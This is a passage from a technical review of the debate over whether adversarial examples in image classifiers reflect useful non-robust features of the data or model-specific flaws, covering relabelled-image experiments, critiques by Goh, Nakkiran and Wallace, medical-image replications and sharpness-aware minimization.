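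In the theorem, the attacker pays a price $C$ for the size of the change instead of facing a fixed budget. Write $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance in direction $i$. The attack then raises the loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^{2}-\,d$$

With two directions, a total variance of 2 and a perturbation penalty of 10, the increase in loss is 0.47 if the variances are 1 and 1. If they are 1.8 and 0.2, the increase is 3.12, nearly seven times as much, and almost all of it comes from the direction with the smaller variance. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions, which is when the two distance measures agree up to scale.

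Robust training leaves the estimated μ unchanged and replaces each variance by a larger one:

$$\sigma_{r}^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

When the attacker's budget is tiny, λ is very large and the learned covariance is practically unchanged. As the budget grows, λ falls. With 1/λ = 0.5, the variances of 1.8 and 0.2 become 2.71 and 0.93, so their ratio drops from nine to about three. The learned covariance is rounder, as if training had mixed the attacker's norm into the data's. The classifier now gives less weight to the narrow direction, although that direction is as informative as before. Ilyas and colleagues therefore described robust training as imposing a prior, meaning a preference for certain features that comes from people rather than from the data.

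The standard learner in this problem recovers the true μ and Σ, so it neither overfits nor misplaces the boundary. Its vulnerability comes entirely from a mismatch between the data and a norm that people chose. This result depends on strong assumptions, namely that the two distributions are normal with the same covariance and that the learner knows their form. The formula for the increase in loss does not contain μ, so it measures how badly the attack damages the learner's fit to the data, not how many labels it flips.

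### Is the definition of a feature empty?

The mismatch interpretation depends on a workable definition of a useful non-robust feature, and two critics found problems with Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Goh looked for such features among linear features for distinguishing trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He split the images into separate directions of variation. The directions with fine detail were both less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly useful and non-robust.

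However, Goh could build a useful non-robust feature in two ways. The first is to add up many fragile directions that are nearly useless individually, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Goh considered this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The second is to mix a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one. In the cat-and-dog example from the previous section, the darkness of the ears averaged +40 for cats and −40 for dogs, and the pattern $v$ was useless. Adding ten times $v$ to the ear darkness gives a feature that still has a usefulness of 0.97. With a budget of 6 steps, an attacker can shift the ear darkness by 6 and the other term by 60, which lowers the average agreement with the label to −0.63. The sum therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though all of its information about the label comes from the ears and $v$ is what makes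 it fragile.

Ilyas and colleagues conceded the point about the definition but replied that their experiments rule this case out. An attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part, so a classifier trained on the attacked and relabelled pictures would learn to associate the ears with the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs, whereas theirs did well on them. Goh also accepted that the experiment separates the two cases, though he called finding a definition that does so an open problem.

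Nakkiran was harsher, calling this definition of non-robust features vacuous because every distribution has them. For any robust feature $f$, another feature agrees with $f$ on all the data but is not robust. It can equal $f$ on the real images and reverse it at nearby points, because a function may take any value where there are no data.

In the linear case, adding a large enough weight along a direction in which the images do not vary makes a robust feature non-robust. The feature keeps the same value on every real image, so it remains just as useful, but an attacker can now change that value by moving an image along the new direction. This is the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin describe. It is the clearest case of a defect in the fitted model, yet the definition would count the result as a useful non-robust feature of the data.

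In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues discussed his experiments and defended their main thesis, but they did not answer this charge. Crawford and colleagues later required that a feature correlate with the label in the distribution itself, but this does not exclude the tilted feature, which correlates with the label as well as the original does. The definition could be restricted to certain functions, such as those that networks tend to learn, but it would then describe the networks as well as the data. We can't use the current definition to determine which interpretation fits a given attack, so we have to rely on the experiments.

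A pattern that passes those experiments may still not be a property of the object in the picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that the predictive patterns networks find may be artefacts and still carry information. For example, a scanner at a hospital that mostly treats severe cases might leave a faint grid on its images. The grid would predict severe disease in new images from that hospital, so a network that uses it has not overfitted in the ordinary sense. But the grid comes from the scanner, and a doctor who ignores it misses nothing about the patient's lungs. Whether an engineer should keep such a pattern or filter it out depends on where future images will come from.

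## Training experiments with relabelled and filtered images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the mismatch reading by changing the training images while keeping the training method the same. If a network is vulnerable because its training data contain useful but fragile patterns, a network trained without those patterns should be more robust, and a new network should be able to learn from those patterns alone. To check both predictions, they built training sets from CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, a part of ImageNet that they sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They tested every network on unaltered photographs.

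### Filtering images through a network

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used an adversarially trained network as a filter, assuming that it relies mostly on robust features. They wrote $g(x)$ for the activations that an image $x$ produces in its second-to-last layer. For each training image $x$, they looked for a new image $x_r$ with nearly the same activations:

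$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The search began from a different training image, picked at random, and changed its pixels over 1,000 small gradient steps. The result then received the label of $x$. Suppose $x$ shows a frog and the starting image shows a truck. The steps move the features that the robust network responds to toward their values in the frog image. Other features should stay as they were in the truck image. Because the starting images are unrelated to the labels, these remaining features don't help predict the label.

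Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the filtered images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set of images using an ordinary network as the filter, which should also preserve non-robust features. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack, ε = 0.25 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
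| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Filtering through the robust network raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5 to 48.2 per cent, although the new network was trained without adversarial examples. The control gained nothing, so the filtering procedure itself can't be the reason. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the filtering network, which makes it unlikely that the procedure just encoded the filtering network's weights in the images.

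Engstrom and colleagues used the result to argue against explanations that blame a standard ingredient of training, such as the network design or gradient descent, because a network with all the usual ingredients became fairly robust once its data changed. The data matter, but they don't fully explain robustness, since adversarial training still did much better. Ilyas and colleagues explained part of this gap. At the smaller attack budget, the new network kept 77 per cent accuracy on the filtered images it had trained on, 62 per cent on new filtered images and 48 per cent on ordinary photographs. About half of the loss was a failure to generalize to new images, and the other half came from the difference between filtered and ordinary images. Networks trained on filtered images also lose nearly all their robustness under stronger attacks.

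The filter may also fail to separate the two kinds of feature cleanly. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), non-robust features respond to patterns that are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. For instance, the texture of a dog's nose may be fragile evidence on its own but also part of the dog's overall shape, which is robust evidence. A filter that preserves the shape will probably keep some of the texture too.

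The pictures in the control set mostly still looked like their starting images, so a person would see, for example, a truck labelled "frog". Yet training on them gave 87.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, the search that produced them had no perturbation budget, so it might have added visible traces of the frog. The relabelled sets rule out this possibility.

### Perturbed images under the wrong labels

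For these sets, Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted PGD attack on an ordinary network. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image toward that class by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, and labelled the result as that class. The images looked almost unchanged, so nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person.

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, every class was equally likely, including the image's own, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures kept their correct label. In the fixed version, the target was always the next class on the list. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so every cat was labelled "deer", every deer "dog", and every truck, at the end of the list, "airplane".

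Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images, in per cent.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 62.0 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7 | 33.4 | 64.4 |

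Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to compare with chance, because well over half of the original classes in that set are dog breeds. The replication almost matched the original accuracy with random targets. With fixed targets it was ten points lower, but still more than three times chance. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs collected by other researchers, and measured accuracies of 55 per cent with random targets and 44 per cent with fixed ones, so the results don't depend on quirks of one much-used test set.

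The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy. With random targets, a cat's visible shape appears equally often under every label, so a network can do little to lower its loss except use the perturbation. With fixed targets, every cat-shaped picture has the label "deer", and a network could fit the whole training set by learning the shapes with their labels shifted by one. A network that had learned only this rule would score close to zero on ordinary photographs, well below chance. To reach 43.7 per cent, the network must have learned the faint patterns, even though the visible shapes were paired with the wrong labels.

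Ilyas and colleagues measured this competition by scoring the same network against the shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as the right answer for a cat. The network agreed with the shifted labels on 16.2 per cent of test images and with the true labels on 43.7 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent of its answers matched neither.

They also ran a control in which the perturbations came from a robust network instead of an ordinary one. An attack on a robust network can't create a strong false pattern within the same budget. The new network followed the visible content, agreeing with the shifted labels on 65.5 per cent of test images and with the true labels on only 5.8 per cent. So networks do learn the visible rule when the perturbations contain no more predictive pattern.

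The figures of 43.7 and 16.2 per cent show that networks can learn non-robust features and that these features predict labels on new images. They don't measure how heavily a network relies on such features when it trains on ordinary photographs. The attack pushed the target pattern as far as the budget allowed, so the pattern may well be stronger in the training pictures than in any natural photograph.

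### Leakage of robust features

With random targets, the perturbation might also add a little robust evidence for the target class. A budget of 0.5 is too small to turn a cat's shape into a deer's, but it may be enough to make the cat very slightly more deer-like, and a new network could learn from that.

Engstrom and colleagues gave a small example of how this can work. A feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by at most 0.1, so the feature is robust. If labels are assigned at random and the attacker shifts each picture toward its assigned label, cats end up at 1.1 if labelled "cat" and 0.9 if labelled "dog", while dogs end up at −0.9 and −1.1. The average is then +0.1 for pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 for pictures labelled "dog".

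A linear classifier fitted to these pictures gives the feature a small positive weight. It classifies only half of the training set correctly, because half of the labels contradict the visible animal. But it classifies every ordinary photograph correctly, because only the sign of the feature matters there. A tiny leak can therefore, in principle, produce excellent test accuracy.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of this happens on CIFAR-10. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each class, and verified mathematically that they met his criteria for robustness to changes of L2 length up to 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the perturbed pictures using only these ten features. With random targets, it classified 23.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. This is 13.5 points above chance, about a quarter of the full network's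 53-point margin. (Goh compared his figure with 88 per cent, but that is the restricted ImageNet result.) He called his result a weak lower bound, because a deep robust network could have supplied better features than a linear one.

A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Perturbations made with a robust network should mainly change robust features, and a new network trained on images perturbed this way toward random targets still reached 25.2 per cent accuracy.

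With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.8 per cent, which is below chance. In the example above, every cat would now have the label "dog" and a feature value of 0.9, and every dog would have the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. The perturbation weakens the misleading visible evidence a little but can't reverse it, so the classifier would learn a negative weight and get every ordinary photograph wrong.

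Goh concluded that the random-target accuracy should be interpreted cautiously, but that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the fixed-target accuracy. He checked robustness only up to a perturbation length of 0.25, while the attacks on the training images went up to 0.5, so some of the features he counted as robust might be non-robust at the larger length. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern about leakage and replied that it had been one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target set.

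### Learning from mistakes without perturbations

A different objection, from Wallace (2019) in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that training on the relabelled sets is an indirect form of model distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an older one by training on its outputs. The older network here is the one the attacker used to make the perturbations. Wallace also argued that the perturbations aren't necessary.

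He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1 per cent of test images correctly. He then replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images with this network's prediction and discarded every image it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unmodified photographs, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set, more than the 43.7 per cent in the fixed-target experiment.

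In a second experiment, Wallace trained a small network on MNIST digits, then used it to label pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these mislabelled pictures classified 91 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, though it had never been trained on digits. Rescaling the clothing pictures to match the digits' average brightness and contrast raised this to 94.5 per cent.

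Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something is distilled in all these cases. It must be the features that the first network uses rather than its weights, because their experiments also worked when the new network had a different architecture. A mediocre network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse in a meadow "frog". The new network learns the same association from this mistake, and the association helps it classify real photographs of frogs, which a useless feature would not do.

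This reply seems right but incomplete, because the information is in different places in the two experiments. In Wallace's set, it is in the labels, since something in the picture led the first network to classify the horse as a frog. In the relabelled sets, each label was chosen at random or by a fixed rule before the attack began, so information from the first network could enter only through the pixel changes. Without those changes, the fixed-target network would have learned to classify every cat as a deer. Learning from mistakes may not require perturbations in general, but that experiment does.

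Wallace also gave a two-dimensional example. He trained a small network on 32 random points with random labels until it fitted them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, recovered 23 of the original labels. No feature can predict random labels on new points, so the second network had learned labels that the first had memorized. But Wallace tested the second network on the same points used to train the first, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on photographs that had not been used to train either network.

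Engstrom and colleagues added that a network's outputs don't always reveal its features. About $d+1$ labelled points are enough to recover a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, but other researchers failed to reconstruct an 18-layer network from its outputs on random noise. Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed not to transfer between networks, also fool the original network, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing. Distillation alone can't explain why training a new network works with ordinary PGD perturbations but not with his.

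Wallace's results weaken the inference that a network must use patterns people can't see if it learns from pictures that look mislabelled. It could instead be learning from something visible, such as a green background. The conclusion that it uses patterns people can't see depends on the small perturbation budget and the fixed targets.

### Fine detail in unaltered photographs

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer pointed to an experiment in which researchers passed ImageNet photographs through an extreme high-pass filter, which removes gradual changes in brightness and keeps only the finest detail. The filtered images look like plain grey rectangles unless the contrast is amplified. Models trained and tested on these images still chose the correct class out of a thousand half of the time. The experiment required neither an attack nor a first network.

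So natural photographs contain predictive patterns that people don't notice, and distillation can't have introduced them. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network uses these patterns when given the whole image, or that attackers alter them.

Hendrycks and Gilmer saw adversarial examples as one case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial regularities that may not hold after deployment. They thought adversarial training replaces some of these regularities with others, and noted that it cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result as support for their own thesis. Their only objection was that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have.

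### Other training methods

All the networks so far learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn their features without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to two altered copies of one image and different activations to other images. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise. Li and colleagues then froze each network and used labels to fit a linear classifier to its activations.

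They filtered images through robust and ordinary supervised networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, but limited the changes in the non-robust set to an L2 length of 0.5. They then divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored at least 0.791 under all four methods. The non-robust set scored 0.433 under contrastive learning and 0.307 under the method with the lowest score, where random guessing would score at least 0.1. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust set scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with diffusion, while the robust set scored 0.880 and 0.861.

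Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, extracting non-robust features from networks trained without labels. The table gives the resulting CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent when the search started from random noise.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked-image network | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
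| Diffusion network | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

Each kind of feature worked best under its own training method, although the masked-image features did almost as well under contrastive learning. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to make the model give a chosen answer.

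Their criterion for a "truly useful" feature is demanding because it counts only the feature's worst result across the methods. A pattern that predicts labels perfectly would fail if it didn't help to fill in a missing patch of an image. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that the patterns predict labels.

The test also puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. A picture in the non-robust set might look like a truck but be labelled "frog". A method that learns without labels will mostly learn to describe the truck, and the linear classifier must then predict "frog" from that description. Masked-image and diffusion models learn by reproducing pixels, and a change of length 0.5 barely affects their loss. They could therefore miss a pattern that perfectly predicts the label.

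This can't be the whole explanation, because contrastive networks learned faint patterns that came from another contrastive network. They reached 60.0 per cent when the search started from noise and 41.8 per cent when it started from photographs. Supervised networks reached only 18.7 and 22.2 per cent on the same two sets. Networks trained by the two methods evidently tend to learn different patterns.

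These patterns are properties of the data, even if they are called shortcuts. If a pattern predicts the labels of photographs that a network has never seen, the correlation exists in those photographs, whichever method finds it. Which of the many such patterns a network learns depends on its training. Crawford and colleagues similarly argue that the task alone doesn't determine the features, because they also depend on how a network processes its input. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests why non-robust features might vary more than robust ones: many equally predictive fragile patterns can accompany a single robust one, and different networks may learn different fragile patterns. Li and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that a dataset contains one fixed set of non-robust features that every model will learn.

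The usefulness of non-robust features can also depend on the task. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reports cases where they don't help models that learn a single class and have to recognize anything outside it.

### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on perturbed and relabelled images beat chance on all five. Their accuracy was 59.2 per cent on tissue slides, where chance is 11 per cent, and 81.6 per cent on chest images for diagnosing pneumonia, where chance is 50 per cent. These figures average accuracy over the classes, so a common diagnosis can't inflate them. Because the targets were random, leaked robust features may account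 for some of the result.

Mouton and colleagues then tested how useful such patterns remain when image quality changes. On unaltered tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 88.6 per cent and an adversarially trained one 76.1 per cent. On copies with blur, noise, compression or altered contrast, the ordinary network scored 24.9 per cent and the adversarially trained one 45.8 per cent. The networks trained on relabelled pictures usually fell to just above chance on such copies, except for pneumonia.

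The fragile patterns therefore helped on new images of the same quality but mostly stopped helping when the quality changed, even without an attacker. However, Mouton and colleagues changed the images artificially and did not include any of these changes in training. Including them might have narrowed the gap. They have not yet tested images from other hospitals.

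## Separating model-specific flaws from predictive features

The relabelled images show that ordinary PGD perturbations contain patterns that predict labels. Not every adversarial example may contain such patterns, because PGD follows the gradient of one network's loss and makes any change that lowers it, including changes that only exploit a quirk of that network. Researchers try to separate the two by testing adversarial examples on other networks trained on the same images from different random starting parameters. A predictive pattern should affect most of these networks, while a quirk of one training run should affect only the network it produced. A *model-specific* adversarial example fools the attacked network but not the others.

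### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran thought that PGD alters both predictive patterns and meaningless quirks. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that makes a model label a dog as a plane will probably make the picture bluer, along with other, meaningless changes. He wanted an attack that makes only the meaningless changes.

He trained an 18-layer network $f$ on CIFAR-10 as the target, and ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from new random starts. He then ran PGD to minimize a combined loss:

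$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

The first term falls as the attacked network gives more probability to the wrong label $y_{\text{targ}}$. The second falls as the ten other networks give more probability to the correct label $y$. Making the dog bluer lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack has to find changes that only $f$ responds to.

The table gives his results in per cent, for perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ and 2.5 in L2. Transfer means that a newly trained network, not among the ten, also predicted the attack's target label. For the last two columns, he repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which each perturbed image gets the label of the next class, and tested the resulting networks on ordinary photographs.

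| Attack | Success on $f$ | Transfer | Trained on perturbed images: true labels | Trained on perturbed images: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new attack fools its target network almost as well as PGD does, but its perturbations rarely transfer to other networks. The network used to test transfer played no part in the attack, so the failure to transfer extends beyond the ten networks the perturbations were designed not to fool. A new network trained on the perturbed images also learned almost nothing about the true labels. Instead, it learned to match what the images visibly showed to the labels they were given, such as calling a cat "deer".

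However, the 2.5 per cent figure probably exaggerates the contrast. The second term of the loss pushes each picture toward its true class, so a cat labelled "deer" may contain stronger cat patterns than before. A network that learns to associate these patterns with "deer" will misclassify ordinary cats, even if the perturbation also contains a little evidence for deer. Random targets avoid this problem, because cat patterns then appear equally often under every label. With random targets, Crawford and colleagues measured 11.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 62.0 per cent for ordinary PGD perturbations. This is cleaner evidence that Nakkiran's perturbations contain almost nothing that a new network can use.

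Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the result. Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer, and networks didn't learn predictive features from them, which is what Ilyas and colleagues would expect if transfer depends on such features. They also pointed out that networks trained on their own fixed-target images followed the faint patterns more often than the visible shapes, so PGD must add more than a small trace of those patterns. Nakkiran's replication supports this less clearly. With his L∞ attack, networks followed the shapes more often, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent, and with L2 they followed the faint patterns slightly more often. The balance evidently depends on the details of the attack.

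The difference between the two kinds of perturbation could also matter to anyone who trains on images from untrusted sources. Nakkiran noted that if training on cats perturbed toward "deer" and labelled "deer" teaches a network to recognize deer, then training on the same images with their correct labels should teach it to call deer "cat". By this argument, an attacker who perturbs every CIFAR-10 training image by an L2 distance of 0.5 could shift the network's answers by one class on 43.7 per cent of test images without changing any labels. By the same argument, if the attacker used Nakkiran's own L∞ perturbations, the network would still classify about 76 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

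### Overfitting on black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a task in which he could trace the flaw to its cause. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (−1 at every pixel) or all white (+1). Random noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.1, and one image in ten has the wrong label. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels withstands any attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.9, so Nakkiran argued that the task has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition.

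He trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test image.

About 1,000 of the training images have wrong labels, and only the pixel noise distinguishes them from correctly labelled ones. To fit them, the network has to respond to that noise, so its output must change sharply over tiny distances. Both kinds of noise are necessary, because without wrong labels there would be nothing to memorize, and without pixel noise the mislabelled images would be identical to the others and no network could fit them. The network learns the right boundary first and distorts it later. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

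The fragility reading describes this network exactly, and a better fit removes the flaw. The task proves that overfitting alone can cause extreme vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how much of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. Photographs differ from one another much more than these squares do, so a network may be able to memorize a mislabelled photograph without bending its decision boundary near most of the others.

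### Measuring the mix in ordinary attacks

Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to get his examples. Crawford and colleagues wanted to know how often ordinary PGD produces model-specific adversarial examples, which they call adversarial bugs, so they needed a score for individual images.

For each attacked network, they trained four more in the same way from different random starts and averaged their outputs. Write $\tilde f(x)$ for the resulting list of class probabilities. The score compares this list for the original image $x_{src}$, with label $y_{src}$, and the perturbed image $x_{adv}$, with target label $y_{adv}$:

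$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and largest when they don't overlap. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for two ordinary images, one from each of the two classes. Dividing by ρ corrects for the ensemble's confidence, since a more confident ensemble gives larger distances between classes. If an attack makes a network classify a cat as a dog, a score near 1 means the ensemble's output has moved as far as it would between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means the attack changed the attacked network's output but barely changed the ensemble's.

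Suppose there are only two classes, and the ensemble gives a typical image 96 per cent probability for its correct class. An attack that lowers this probability to 94 per cent scores about 0.04. One that lowers it to 60 per cent scores 0.45, although the ensemble still classifies the image correctly. Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful attacks that score below 0.05, so they count only examples that barely change the ensemble's probabilities. Many attacks that score higher may still fail to transfer.

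The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for targeted L∞ attacks with 100 steps. A dash marks a budget for which they gave no figure.

| Budget ε | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | Adversarially trained network: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 51.4 | – | – |
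| 3/255 | 3.7 | 32.3 | 83.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 78.8 | 29.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 61.6 | 26.1 |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | – | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4 | 2.3 |

At the smallest budget, half of the successful attacks on the ordinary network are model-specific by this strict standard. At 8/255, the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, almost none are. The adversarially trained network shows the same shift, but only between 16/255 and 32/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the share for an ordinary network falls from 22.3 per cent at 3/255 to 0.6 per cent at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues concluded that exploiting a model-specific flaw often takes a smaller change than altering a predictive feature, and that gradient attacks tend to alter predictive features once the budget is large enough.

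Model-specific flaws still exist around nearly every image, despite the 0.1 per cent figure. At the same budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled its target on 98.6 per cent of images while other networks kept the right answer. Ordinary PGD no longer relies on these flaws alone, because it keeps lowering the loss for all 100 steps, even after the network's answer changes. With a large budget, it can exploit a model-specific flaw and also alter a shared feature, and the score reflects only the change to the shared feature.

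Crawford and colleagues say adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack. The 26.1 per cent at 8/255 is consistent with this because it is a share of a much smaller number of successful attacks. The adversarially trained network loses about 26 points of accuracy at that budget, so strictly model-specific examples account for roughly 7 images in 100, compared with about 14 in 100 for the ordinary network at an eighth of the budget. The protection is stronger on SVHN, where only 3.9 per cent of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network score below 0.05 at 8/255.

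A separate test supports the distinction without using other networks. During training, Crawford and colleagues had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. They then applied the same changes to adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1 per cent of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent returned to the correct label. This suggests that model-specific examples occupy small, isolated regions. Plots of the loss around a few examples also show a much sharper dip around a model-specific example than around an ordinary photograph. The test doesn't establish that the changes would work as a defence, because the attacker didn't know about them and could have allowed for them.

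### Training for a flatter loss

If sharp dips cause the model-specific examples, a method that smooths the fit should remove them. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon;\,x,y)\Big]$$

Here $w$ is the list of parameters, ε is a change to them, and ρ (unrelated to the divisor above) limits the size of that change. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the inner maximum is over changes to the parameters, not the images. Engineers developed SAM to improve ordinary accuracy.

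Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also improves robustness against very small changes to an image. Under an attack with an L2 budget of 32/255, or about 0.13, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 31.7 per cent accuracy and one trained with SAM kept 51.8 per cent. On unaltered images, their accuracies were 94.5 and 94.7 per cent. An adversarially trained network kept 84.8 per cent accuracy under the same attack, but reached only 89.2 per cent on unaltered images.

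Zhang and colleagues argued that SAM makes networks rely more on robust features. Their intuition comes from a single linear layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Changing the input by δ adds $W\delta$ to the output, and changing the weights by δ adds $\delta x$. Both changes alter the output, so later layers that tolerate one may also tolerate the other.

Zhang and colleagues supported this with a theorem about the kind of problem that Tsipras and colleagues had used, with one strong clue and $n$ weak ones, each shifted toward the label by η on average. They measured reliance on the strong clue by dividing its weight by the sum of the other weights. Adversarial training with a budget ε below η multiplies this ratio by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$, so a budget of half η doubles it. SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon^2$, where ε now limits the change to the weights.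 Even when ε is 0.3, the ratio rises by only 6 per cent. The theorem predicts the right direction, but the effect it predicts looks too small to explain a gain of 20 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a result from such a simple model doesn't carry over directly to deep networks.

Crawford and colleagues offered a different explanation, which they tested with their score. With SAM training, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 at ε = 1/255 fell from 51.4 per cent to 9.2 per cent. On SVHN at 3/255, the share fell from 22.3 per cent to practically zero.

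They also measured how hard it is to alter the features that the networks share. An attack searched for the smallest change that would fool the target network, but it could use only the ensemble's gradients, so it had no information about flaws specific to that network. On CIFAR-10, the average change to the most altered pixel value was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3/255, for both ordinary training and SAM. For adversarial training it was 0.051, or 13/255. Although SAM had removed many of the model-specific examples, it left the shared features as fragile as ordinary training did.

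A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. At 1/255, the attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 28 points, and the examples scoring below 0.05 account for about 14 of those points. SAM raised robust accuracy by about 13 points, from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent. At 5/255, the accuracy of both networks fell to 0.7 per cent.

Some of the shift in the scores could instead come from SAM making networks more alike. Each ensemble used the same training method as the network under attack, so greater similarity would make attacks transfer more easily and raise the scores even if no flaws disappeared. That similarity would not explain the gain in robust accuracy.

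SAM comes close to a defence that only improves the fit, so its results are directly relevant to both readings. It raised robust accuracy for tiny perturbation budgets without lowering ordinary accuracy, as the fragility reading predicts. On CIFAR-10, it gave no gain for budgets of about 5/255 or more, which is the result the mismatch reading predicts.

### Why filtered images protect so little

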